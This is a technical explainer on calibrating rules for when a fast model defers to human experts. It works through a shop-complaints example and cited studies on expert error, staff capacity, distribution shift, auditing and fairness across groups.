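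Suppose a decision by the shop's staff costs $3 and one by the fast model costs a cent. At 68% coverage, the shop saves $2.03 per complaint. The staff had to decide the 500 calibration complaints anyway, so calibration added only the $5 cost of running the fast model, which the shop recovers after three complaints. If the staff had decided those complaints only for calibration, it would have cost $1,505, which the shop would have recovered after about 740 complaints.

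The same arithmetic helps decide whether to collect more labels. With 1,000 calibration complaints and the same error rates, a threshold of 0.4 would have 18 errors and a bound of 2.7%, so it would pass and coverage would rise to 80%. The extra 12 percentage points would save 36 cents per complaint. If the 500 extra decisions were made only for calibration, the savings would cover their cost after about 4,200 complaints.

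Calibration takes more work for the robot than for the shop. In the shop, one expert label per complaint is enough to test every candidate threshold, because the fast model's answer doesn't depend on the threshold. For the robot, the threshold changes when it asks for help and therefore what position it ends up in, so Liu and colleagues have to rerun every episode for each threshold. Testing ten thresholds on 200 episodes takes 2,000 runs.

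A better score can also cost more than it saves. Jung and colleagues measured the cost of their judging system relative to asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one simulated annotator per judge, the system cost 0.66 times as much as this baseline and covered 60.9% of the chatbot comparisons at the 85% target. With five, it cost 2.85 times as much as the baseline and covered 63.2%. Whether the extra 2.3 percentage points are worth the added cost depends on the price of a human verdict, which these figures don't include.

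## When the expert is a person who errs and has limited time

So far, we have assumed that staff decide every deferred complaint correctly and have time for all of them. In practice, staff sometimes make mistakes, and their hours are limited. Their mistakes change what the guarantee means, and deferring at the required threshold may give them more complaints than they have time to handle.

### Small loss relative to the expert

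Write y for the correct answer to a case, h for the expert's answer and ŷ for the fast model's. The combined system can be wrong in two ways:

- The rule deferred the case and h is wrong.
- The rule kept the case and ŷ is wrong. Then either h is wrong too, or ŷ differs from h.

Every system error is therefore a case the expert gets wrong, a kept case on which the model and the expert disagree, or both. If the loss is 1 for each disagreement, kept disagreements have probability R(û). Let e be the expert's error rate over all cases, including those the rule never sends to the expert. Then

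P(system wrong) ≤ e + R(û) ≤ e + ε,

where the second inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration sample. If the shop's staff are wrong on 4% of complaints, a 3% tolerance limits the system's error rate to 7%. Calibration reveals nothing about the 4%, because it treats every staff decision as correct. The guarantee limits only how much worse than the staff the system can be.

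The system may make fewer errors than the staff. Its error rate is e + A − B, where e is the staff's error rate, A is the share of cases that the model keeps and gets wrong but the staff would get right, and B is the share that it keeps and gets right but the staff would get wrong. Counting every disagreement as a loss penalizes the model for B as well as A. A model that was always right would still disagree with these staff on the 4% of complaints they get wrong, so a 3% limit on disagreements would prevent it from keeping every complaint.

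The alternative loss in *PAC Reasoning* measures only A, because it is 1 only when the expert is right and the fast model is wrong. Limiting A to ε also keeps the system's error rate at or below e + ε, since B can only lower that rate. This loss is never larger than the disagreement loss, so the fast model can keep at least as many cases at the same ε.

The alternative loss requires knowing the correct answer only where the model and the staff disagree, which is nine complaints at a threshold of 0.4. Suppose a senior reviewer, who doesn't know which answer came from the model, sides with the staff on six, with the model on two, and with neither on one. Six losses in 500 give an exact bound of 2.4%, so 0.4 now passes and the fast model can handle 80% of complaints. The shop may switch to this loss even after the disagreement test has failed. The switch can only raise the selected threshold,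 so trying the stricter test first doesn't increase the chance of choosing one that is too high.

### One person's labels and a panel's labels

People doing the same task often disagree. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses two sets of images that many people have labelled. The labellers' average accuracy was 94.9% on one set and 85.9% on the other, whose images had added noise. A perfect model would disagree with a randomly chosen labeller on about 5% of the first set. If calibration labels come from whoever was on duty, some of the model's measured loss comes from the labellers' mistakes, which lowers coverage.

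A panel can produce cleaner labels by majority vote or by adjudication, in which another person settles disagreements. British breast screening uses two readers for each mammogram and sometimes a third to arbitrate. In one large set of such screenings, the first reader alone detected 62.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.8% of women without cancer, and double reading with arbitration raised these figures to 67.6% and 96.1% (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*).

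Panel labels cause a problem if one person then handles the deferred cases, because those cases no longer have zero loss against the panel's answer z. The risk becomes

R(u) + P( U(x) ≥ u and h ≠ z ).

Suppose a staff member disagrees with the panel on 10% of the complaints deferred at a threshold of 0.3. The deferred complaints are 32% of all complaints, so the second term is 3.2%, which alone exceeds the tolerance. The fallback of sending every complaint to the expert would also exceed the limit, because the same person would make the same errors there.

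The simplest solution is to produce the calibration labels by the same process that handles the deferred cases. Otherwise, the shop has to test the total risk, including the staff member's errors. As with the middle model, this total can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Fixed-sequence testing is still valid, but the shop has no known safe rule to start from, so the procedure may find no acceptable rule.

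### Hard for the model, hard for the expert

A high uncertainty score is evidence that the fast model may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed people wildlife-camera photographs that an image model had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. When people didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve.

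Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the rule that minimizes total error plus the cost of asking the expert. Let p_f(x) and p_e(x) be the probabilities that the fast model and the expert are right on case x, and let c be the cost of asking, measured in errors. The best rule defers when

p_e(x) − p_f(x) > c.

A confidence threshold uses only p_f. It achieves the same trade-off between error and deferral as a threshold on p_f − p_e if both quantities rank cases in the same order. This is true, for instance, if the expert is equally accurate on every case, as a perfect expert would be.

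Suppose the shop has 50 complaints about disputed wear, on which the model is wrong 45% of the time and the staff 40%. It also has 50 about a recently changed returns policy, on which the model is wrong 30% of the time and the staff 4%. If the staff have time for only 50, a confidence threshold would send them the disputes and avoid 2.5 errors on average, whereas sending them the policy complaints would avoid 13.

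Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrate several such failures with image models. In one test, the second model was a specialist trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but only a small fraction of the others. A confidence threshold wasted deferrals on non-dog photographs, where the specialist was weak. In another, some classes had random training labels, so the second model was no better on them than the first. The threshold still deferred those cases because the first model was unsure. They also show that the threshold can fail when the data change after training.

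Research on *learning to defer* tries to estimate how the model compares with the expert. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) defer a case when the model's estimated error rate exceeds the expert's estimated error rate plus a fixed penalty for deferring. They found that two popular training methods fit the data poorly when the penalty is above zero, because it spreads the model's probabilities too evenly across the labels. They therefore train without the penalty and add it to the comparison afterwards.

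Jitkrittum and colleagues instead leave both models unchanged and train a small network to use the first model's output to predict the difference in accuracy between them. This worked better than a confidence threshold in their three failure cases, but the network could overfit when the difference was hard to predict. A shop would also need past complaints, each with the staff's decision and a separately established correct answer.

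Learning to defer doesn't by itself keep the error rate below a chosen ε. The shop could use an estimated difference as its uncertainty score, since the calibration guarantee holds for any score fixed in advance. But when the model keeps a disputed-wear complaint, the usual overall risk would count any disagreement with the staff as an error, even though the staff are wrong on these complaints almost as often as the model. To account for that, the shop has to test the total error rate against correct answers.

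### Comparing clinicians and models in medical imaging

Dvijotham and colleagues built CoDoC, a system that uses an existing diagnostic model's confidence score to decide when to defer to a clinician. They used past cases with a score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis to estimate how well the model and the clinician performed at each score. They smoothed the estimates so that a few unusual cases would not decide the result. CoDoC defers at scores where the clinician's estimated performance is better.

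They tested it on British mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. With deferral to the usual double reading, CoDoC correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, compared with 96.1% for double reading of every case, and detected about the same share of cancers. The average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. (The summary reports 25% fewer false positives, but these percentages imply about a fifth.)

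For tuberculosis, all five commercial AI systems outperformed the radiologists on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Deferring some X-rays to a radiologist still reduced false positives for three of the systems, so a person who is less accurate overall can still be worth asking about some cases. Deferral did not help the two strongest systems. Even when the researchers allowed up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and fitted them to the test data, which should overstate the benefit, they found almost no improvement.

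Other information about the patient might reveal differences in accuracy between the expert and the model that a confidence score misses. For liver disease, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis.

### More deferred cases than the staff can review

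The shop's threshold of 0.3 sends 32% of complaints to the staff. Suppose they can review only 20%, or 100 in every 500. A threshold of 0.4 defers exactly 100, but its error bound of 3.1% is just over the limit. Lowering the threshold enough to remove one of the nine errors would defer more than 100, so no threshold meets both limits.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) minimizes error within a capacity limit. If deferred cases have no loss, the best rule defers the least certain cases up to the limit, choosing at random among ties that don't all fit. Finding the cutoff requires scores but no labels. If the shop sets its threshold at 0.4 purely because of capacity, it hasn't searched the labels for a passing threshold, so the single-threshold bound applies. The shop can then say with 95% confidence that its overall risk is at most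 3.1%, and decide whether that is acceptable.

If the shop insists on 3%, it has several ways to make room:

- It can label more complaints, since 0.4 would pass with 1,000 of them at the same error rates.
- It can have a reviewer settle the disagreements, as in the example above, where the bound fell to 2.4%.
- It can improve the fast model or its score, or add the middle model, which left only 12% of complaints for the staff.
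- It can hire more staff or let customers wait longer.

Even a rule that defers 20% on average will sometimes exceed the staff's capacity. If the shop receives 500 complaints a week, it will defer more than 100 in nearly half of all weeks. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model the resulting queue. Their best policy defers a case when the model's probability of being right is below

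1 − M / C,

where C is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of one more deferral, including the extra waiting it causes for later cases. Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $30. If M is $3 when the queue is empty, the model answers only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises M to $9, 70% is enough.

Their algorithm uses the experts' answers to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It receives answers only for deferred cases, so it assumes low accuracy at first and defers more often until it has enough evidence. Its guarantee covers the total penalty for errors, reviews and waiting, but does not limit the error rate. The analysis also assumes that experts are always right.

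Under its own guarantee, the shop can lower its threshold of 0.3 when the staff have spare time, but it can't raise it on busy days.

A total limit can be met while one person is overloaded, so *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each person or model its own long-run limit. Bary and colleagues choose the person best at telling apart the answers still plausible for a given case. This reduced the number of cases per person consulted by up to a factor of 11 compared with always choosing the most accurate person. Their main experiment assumed detailed knowledge of each person's past mistakes, which a shop with few decisions per employee would lack.

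Heavy workloads may also make people less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. The paper simulates experts who improve briefly as they warm up and then tire. One starts at 90% accuracy, soon reaches 100%, and falls to 85% after deciding 37.5% of a session's cases. A deferral rule that accounted for workload was more accurate than existing methods at the same coverage, but the study did not measure fatigue in real people.

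If real staff tire in a similar way, deferring more cases lowers R(u) but raises e. The fallback of sending every case to the expert has zero overall risk by definition, but with a small team it could produce the most wrong decisions.

### How people treat a deferred case

CoDoC's evaluation used opinions clinicians had recorded without the system, so it assumes they would judge an image the same way if the system had deferred it to them. Experiments suggest that this is not always true.

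Bondi and colleagues showed each of 198 participants 80 deferred photographs. With each photograph, participants learned that the model had deferred, saw its prediction, got both pieces of information or got neither. They were right 61.9% of the time when they learned only about the deferral and 58.4% of the time when they got neither. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult.

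Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than chance. This is a reason for the shop to tell staff that the model deferred a complaint but to hide its proposed decision. However, the researchers recruited paid participants online and don't expect the same pattern in every task.

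A study of clinicians gave a less favourable result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in an online survey. Each patient had trouble breathing, with up to three possible causes, and an AI model scored each cause separately. In one group, the model replaced its doubtful scores with a message that it deferred to the clinician, but still showed its other scores. The table covers only the causes for which the model's score was likely to mislead.

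| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments (42%, up from 31%). That rise was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. Clinicians may have taken a missing score for a cause as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Among the 78 clinicians who had used AI tools in their practice, missed treatments rose by only two percentage points, but the study was too small to establish a difference between them and the other clinicians.

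The experiment may make deferral look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong score, whereas an uncertainty score would miss some. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison. The shop's task resembles the photograph experiment more closely, because each complaint needs one decision, which the model withholds entirely when it defers.

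The shop's calibration labels likewise come from staff who worked without the rule. Let h₀ be the decision a staff member would make in that setting, and h₁ the decision on a deferred complaint once the rule is running. The argument at the start of this section then gives

P(system wrong) ≤ R(u) + P( U(x) < u and h₀ ≠ y ) + P( U(x) ≥ u and h₁ ≠ y ).

Calibration limits only R(u). If the staff's error rate on the deferred 32% of complaints rose from 10% to 15%, the system's error rate would rise by 1.6 percentage points while R(u) stayed the same. The shop can measure the staff's error rate by having a reviewer decide a random sample of deferred complaints again without seeing the original decisions.

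## When deployment differs from calibration, or one group from another

The shop's guarantee at a threshold of 0.3 covers complaints from the same population as its 500 calibration complaints, provided the same fast model answers them and its answers are compared with decisions by the same staff. *PAC Reasoning* notes that calibration may have to be repeated whenever the models, the score, the loss or the population of cases changes.

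A change in the mix of cases does limited harm if the error rate at each score stays the same. The overall risk at a threshold of 0.3 is the average of the error rates in each score range, weighted by the share of complaints in that range. In the shop's data those rates were 0% below 0.1, 1.8% from 0.1 to 0.2 and 3.8% from 0.2 to 0.3, and deferred complaints count as zero. Going by these figures, no new mix could raise the overall risk above 3.8%, and more hard complaints scoring above 0.3 would lower it.

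There is no such ceiling if the relation between score and error changes. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. Complaints about purchases between 31 and 60 days old make up 6% of the total, and the fast model keeps granting refunds for them with high confidence. The complaints, the model and the scores are the same as before, but the change in the expert's standard raises the overall risk from about 1% to 7%.

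If the shop rents the fast model, the supplier can also change it without notice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a betting test that compares a supplier's answers with those of the promised model. In simulations where 30% of the answers were substituted, the test needed about 28 samples on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family, and about 68 to detect an unrelated one. It almost never detected a change in the model's sampling temperature. A shop that detects a substitution still has to recalibrate the threshold, because the test doesn't measure the new model's error rate.

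### More deferral or more confident errors

*PAC Reasoning* calibrated on the usual mathematics problems and then tested on AIME, a much harder competition. The uncertainty score based on token probabilities rose with the difficulty, so the rule deferred 98.3% of the problems and had no measured loss. But it used 33% more tokens than the reasoning model alone, because nearly all of the fast model's attempts were discarded. When the score was based on stated confidence instead, the rule deferred 78.3% of the problems and had a loss of 1%, within the 2% tolerance.

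A low loss after a change doesn't always mean that the threshold worked. In another test, *PAC Reasoning* applied a threshold calibrated on mathematics to programming, with a 10% tolerance. When the rule used stated confidence, it deferred only 0.6% of the programming problems and had a loss of 7.3%. The fast model was good enough at programming to stay within the tolerance with almost no deferral.

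Shen found the opposite after applying thresholds set on science questions to questions about common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% limit on risk among accepted cases. The last two columns of the table show the results after rescaling each model's confidence separately for each task.

| Model | Coverage | Errors among kept answers | Coverage, rescaled | Errors among kept, rescaled |
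|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0.0% | None kept |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Four of the models were about as confident on the new questions as on the old ones, so they kept almost all of them instead of deferring. Rescaling helped the largest Gemma model, which ranked its answers fairly well. But rescaling needs labels from the new task and can't fix a poor ranking. Three of the five models had no certified threshold on the science questions, so at least those three thresholds must have come from observed error rates. The excess therefore reflects weak thresholds as well as the change of task.

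Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested decision models of the kind the shop might use in *SHIFT-JEV*. They set thresholds with exact binomial bounds and a 10% limit on accepted-case risk, then changed the subject matter, the frequencies of the answers or the list of options. With one minus the top probability as the score, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests and the larger one in five. A learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced these counts to five and three. The tests shared many items, so they are not 27 independent results. On bank queries with 77 possible intents and on financial tweets, even the 5% of answers in which the smaller model was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have accepted many of them and stayed within the 10% limit.

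### Distance from familiar cases

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a natural remedy, which is to measure how far a new case lies from the training data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this distance detected errors less well than ordinary confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.923 for one minus the top probability. Adding the distance to two confidence scores lowered their joint AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

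The weaker ranking also reduced coverage. The table gives the share of test images the model could accept using each score, with risk on accepted cases limited to 5%.

| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Distance | None | None | 62.0% |
| Two confidence scores and distance | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |

*ShiftGuard* includes no tests on shifted data. Its results come from one network and one simple distance measure on ordinary images, so they don't show whether distance helps with unfamiliar images.

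Saeed and colleagues tested distance on changed data, and it ranked errors barely better than chance. The model found some unfamiliar tasks easy and got some familiar-looking questions wrong. But distance worked well for detecting a change in the stream as a whole. When all the incoming cases came from a new subject, a detector based on distance flagged the change in at least 97% of simulated streams, after about a dozen cases.

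That detector almost never detected a change in how often each answer was the correct one, because each individual case still looked normal. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's answers with their usual values caught 95% to 99% of these changes, after about 36 cases. Its false-alarm rate was 6% to 10%, above the intended 5%.

Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On general exam questions, this reduced the share of streams that exceeded the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Because the stricter threshold still often failed, an alarm is a reason to defer every case until there are new labels, if the staff have time. None of these detectors would detect the shorter return period, because it changes neither the complaints nor the model's answers.

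### Auditing the cases that nobody checks

All the loss comes from kept complaints, for which the shop has no expert decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system observes outcomes only for the people it accepts. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In deferral, the cases without labels are the ones the fast model keeps. Customer appeals supply only some of the missing labels, since few people appeal against a refund they shouldn't have received.

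A random audit supplies the missing labels. Suppose the shop receives 500 complaints a week and the fast model keeps 340. The shop sends each of those 340 to the staff with 10% probability, without showing them the model's decision. At $3 each, the roughly 34 audits a week cost about $102, a tenth of what the fast model saves.

After ten weeks the shop has about 340 audited decisions. If five are wrong, the exact 95% upper bound on the risk on accepted cases is 3.1%. Multiplying by the coverage of 68% gives a bound of 2.1% on the overall risk for that period.

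This calculation is valid for one look at a time fixed in advance. But people often check audits repeatedly, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and the betting method from the section on confidence bounds allows for that. The gambler now bets that the error rate is too high. A 3% overall limit at 68% coverage corresponds to an accepted-case risk of 4.4%, so with a stake of 1 each audited loss L multiplies the gambler's money by

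1 + (L − 0.044).

The money starts at one unit. Each error multiplies it by 1.956, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.956. If the error rate is 4.4% or less, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how often the shop checks the total.

If the error rate among kept complaints jumps to 10% just as the game begins, the alarm takes about 120 audits on average to sound, or three to four weeks, and the fast model makes about 120 wrong decisions in the meantime. A smaller rise, to 6%, puts the overall risk at 4.1% and takes more than 1,000 audits, or over seven months, to detect even with the best fixed stake.

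A jump in errors takes longer to detect when it follows a good stretch. After ten weeks with five errors in 340 audits, the gambler would have less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit and would have to win back that loss once errors rose. The shop can instead divide the unit equally among 52 games and start one each week. If the error rate never exceeds 4.4%, the total money still has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units during the year. A game that starts in the week of the jump needs about 270 audits, or eight weeks, to turn its 1/52 of a unit into 20.

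A monitor also has to cover the cases where errors occur. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies software changes that a company releases based on offline tests, without a live experiment. In one simulated break, a monitor that used only the results of live experiments raised an alarm in 1.7% of runs. The shop would have the same problem if it tracked the model's accuracy only on deferred complaints.

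The shop might want to audit doubtful kept complaints more often than confident ones. The best plan in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* makes the audit probability proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, but never lower than a fixed minimum. Without that minimum, the audit would rarely check confident decisions, which are the ones the shorter return period makes wrong. Varying the probability helped only a little in the paper's simulations, where equal probabilities gave a variance just 7.7% above the ideal.

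*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies a similar sequential test to credit models. The test checks how strongly defaults still depend on the score and ignores changes in the total number of defaults. For the shop, a test like this would show when the score stopped separating good decisions from bad ones, even in a month with few errors.

### Reweighting old labels

If only the mix of inputs changes, the shop can reuse its calibration labels by giving each case the weight

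w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of how common such a case is now to how common it was. The new overall risk is the old average of w(x) times the loss.

Suppose 50 of the 500 calibration complaints were in a second language, and four of the five errors at a threshold of 0.3 were among them. If second-language complaints then rise from 10% to 30% of new complaints, each one in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each of the others gets 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The estimated risk rises from 1.0% to (4 × 3 + 1 × 0.78)/500 = 2.6%. The normal approximation gives an upper bound of 4.5%, so 0.3 no longer passes and the shop has to test lower thresholds.

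The shop can count the complaints in each language without expert labels, but the weights are right only if the mix of complaints within each language, and the correct decisions on them, haven't changed. A type of complaint missing from the calibration set can't get a valid weight. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) similarly uses reweighting only for shifts that the user can quantify. It also covers shifts that the deployed policy causes, as when customers learn which wording gets an automatic refund.

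### Moving the threshold as labels arrive

Online methods adjust the threshold continually and assume nothing about how the cases change. In a simple version, the shop estimates the overall loss L_t from each week's audits and sets

u_{t+1} = u_t + η(ε − L_t),

where η is a step size. A bad week lowers the threshold and a good week raises it. Adding up the updates over T weeks and rearranging gives

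average of L_t = ε + (u₁ − u_{T+1}) / (ηT).

The threshold can't keep falling, because at 0 or below the rule defers every case, so the loss is zero and the next update raises the threshold. The excess over ε therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. With η = 1 and a starting threshold of 0.3, if the threshold ends the year at 0, the average estimated loss is 3% + 0.3/52, or about 3.6%.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one from calibration because it covers a long-run average and permits any number of bad weeks if good ones offset them. A shop that alternated between 6% and 0% would satisfy it.

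Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, tested a more elaborate version on satellite maps of chlorophyll in the South China Sea. A model sharpens each day's coarse map, and the system keeps the areas where the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. The loss is the largest error in the kept area, capped at 1. The true map arrives seven days later, and the threshold falls if the loss exceeded the limit on too many recent days. The system runs four copies of this update with different step sizes and averages their thresholds, giving more weight to the copies that have worked well.

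| Threshold, with a 10% limit | Average risk | Days over the limit | Seven-day averages over the limit | Area kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9.9% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 57.5% |
| Updated daily | 7.4% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 41.7% |

The fixed threshold also met the limit on average, which is all that conformal risk control guarantees. The updates mainly prevented long runs of bad days, but reduced the kept area. A single step size did almost as well as the combination of four.

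The long-run theorem in *CARM* requires the smallest threshold to be safe every day. For a 10% limit, the theorem defines "safe" as a risk of at most 5.1%, but the proof for four step sizes needs a risk of at most 2.0%. In deferral, the fallback of sending every case to the expert meets both requirements.

Feedback is the harder condition for the shop to meet, because it learns the truth only for audited complaints, while the satellite system eventually learns it for every area it kept. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) handles late and incomplete labels by dividing the update from each label that arrives by the probability of receiving it. With a 10% audit, each error the shop finds counts as ten and adds two percentage points to that week's estimated loss. η therefore has to be small enough that one unlucky audit doesn't move the threshold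 far.

### Agents that act in steps

When a system acts in steps, deferral changes its later inputs. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small language model carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. When its uncertainty about an action exceeded a threshold, a large model chose the action instead. The researchers set the threshold so that the large model would act about five times per task, and did not try to bound the error rate.

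With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the agent completed 80.8% of tasks, compared with 68.3% for the small model alone and 78.3% for the large one. The large model chose only about 15% of the actions. Calling the large model at random steps gave 77.0%, so most of the gain came from having its help, not from choosing when to use it. The difference between 77.0% and 80.8% is within sampling noise for 400 tasks.

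The calibration runs used the small model alone. Once the large model takes some of the actions, the agent reaches different situations, so the later uncertainty scores come from a different distribution. As a result, the number of calls to the large model was slightly off target in these experiments. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest a warm-up period with deferral switched on, during which the threshold adjusts until the number of calls meets the target.

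A low limit on mistakes per step can also leave a high failure rate for whole tasks. If each of 20 steps has an independent 3% chance of a fatal mistake, 46% of tasks fail. Because steps within a task are not in fact independent, a confidence bound should count the 2,411 steps in the 100 calibration tasks as only 100 observations. Treating the whole task as one case, as in the robot experiments described earlier, solves both problems but requires new runs for every threshold.

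### A small group behind a good average

The second-language complaints can also cause trouble when nothing changes. The table shows the calibration data at a threshold of 0.3.

| Complaints | Number | Kept | Errors | Overall risk | Accepted-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second language | 50 | 40 | 4 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Main language | 450 | 300 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| All | 500 | 340 | 5 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

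The rule passes the 3% test for complaints as a whole, but one in ten automatic decisions on second-language complaints is wrong. It also leaves a larger share of those complaints to the model, because the model is overconfident about them. If a group makes up a share g of all cases, an overall limit of ε allows that group's overall risk to reach ε/g, which is 30% for second-language complaints.

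A stricter threshold may not reduce such a group's risk on accepted cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers five datasets on which models learn misleading shortcuts, such as using a person's gender to guess hair colour. As coverage fell, average accuracy on accepted cases rose in all five, but for hair colour, accuracy fell in the group where the model was weakest. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the next weakest, so the gap between them grew.

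Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence, made negative when its answer is wrong. A cutoff τ keeps right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of at most −τ. Suppose margins follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In a group with a mean margin of 1, accuracy rises from 84% with no cutoff to 96% at τ = 1. In a group with a mean of −0.25, it falls from 40% to 32%, because the group's confident answers are mostly wrong. For normal and many other symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the cutoff if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

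Training the model to minimize loss on its worst group, which requires group labels for the training data, made the groups' margins more alike. A stricter cutoff then helped the weakest group on every dataset. When the fast model defers to an expert, lowering the uncertainty threshold also can't raise any group's overall risk.

To guarantee a limit for each group, the shop needs a separate bound for each one. The second-language group, with four errors in 50 complaints, has a bound of 17% on its overall risk. Even with no errors, the group would need 99 complaints to meet a 3% limit, and a random sample would have to contain about 990 complaints to include that many. To show with 95% confidence that ten groups all meet the limit, the shop can allow each bound a failure probability of 0.5%, which requires at least 174 error-free complaints per group. That is 1,740 labels, or $5,220, if the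 shop samples each group separately. With random sampling, it would need about 8,700 complaints to get 174 from a group that makes up 2% of the total.

Small samples also caused problems when Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on several new subjects and set a separate threshold for each, using 160 labelled items per subject. Under a 10% limit, the smaller model kept five of the financial tweets and got two wrong, while the larger kept 22 and got six wrong.

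Until the shop has enough labels, it can send every second-language complaint to the staff. This lowers coverage from 68% to 60% and eliminates four of the five errors. The guarantee on overall risk holds even though the shop chose this after seeing the labels, because the change only adds deferrals.
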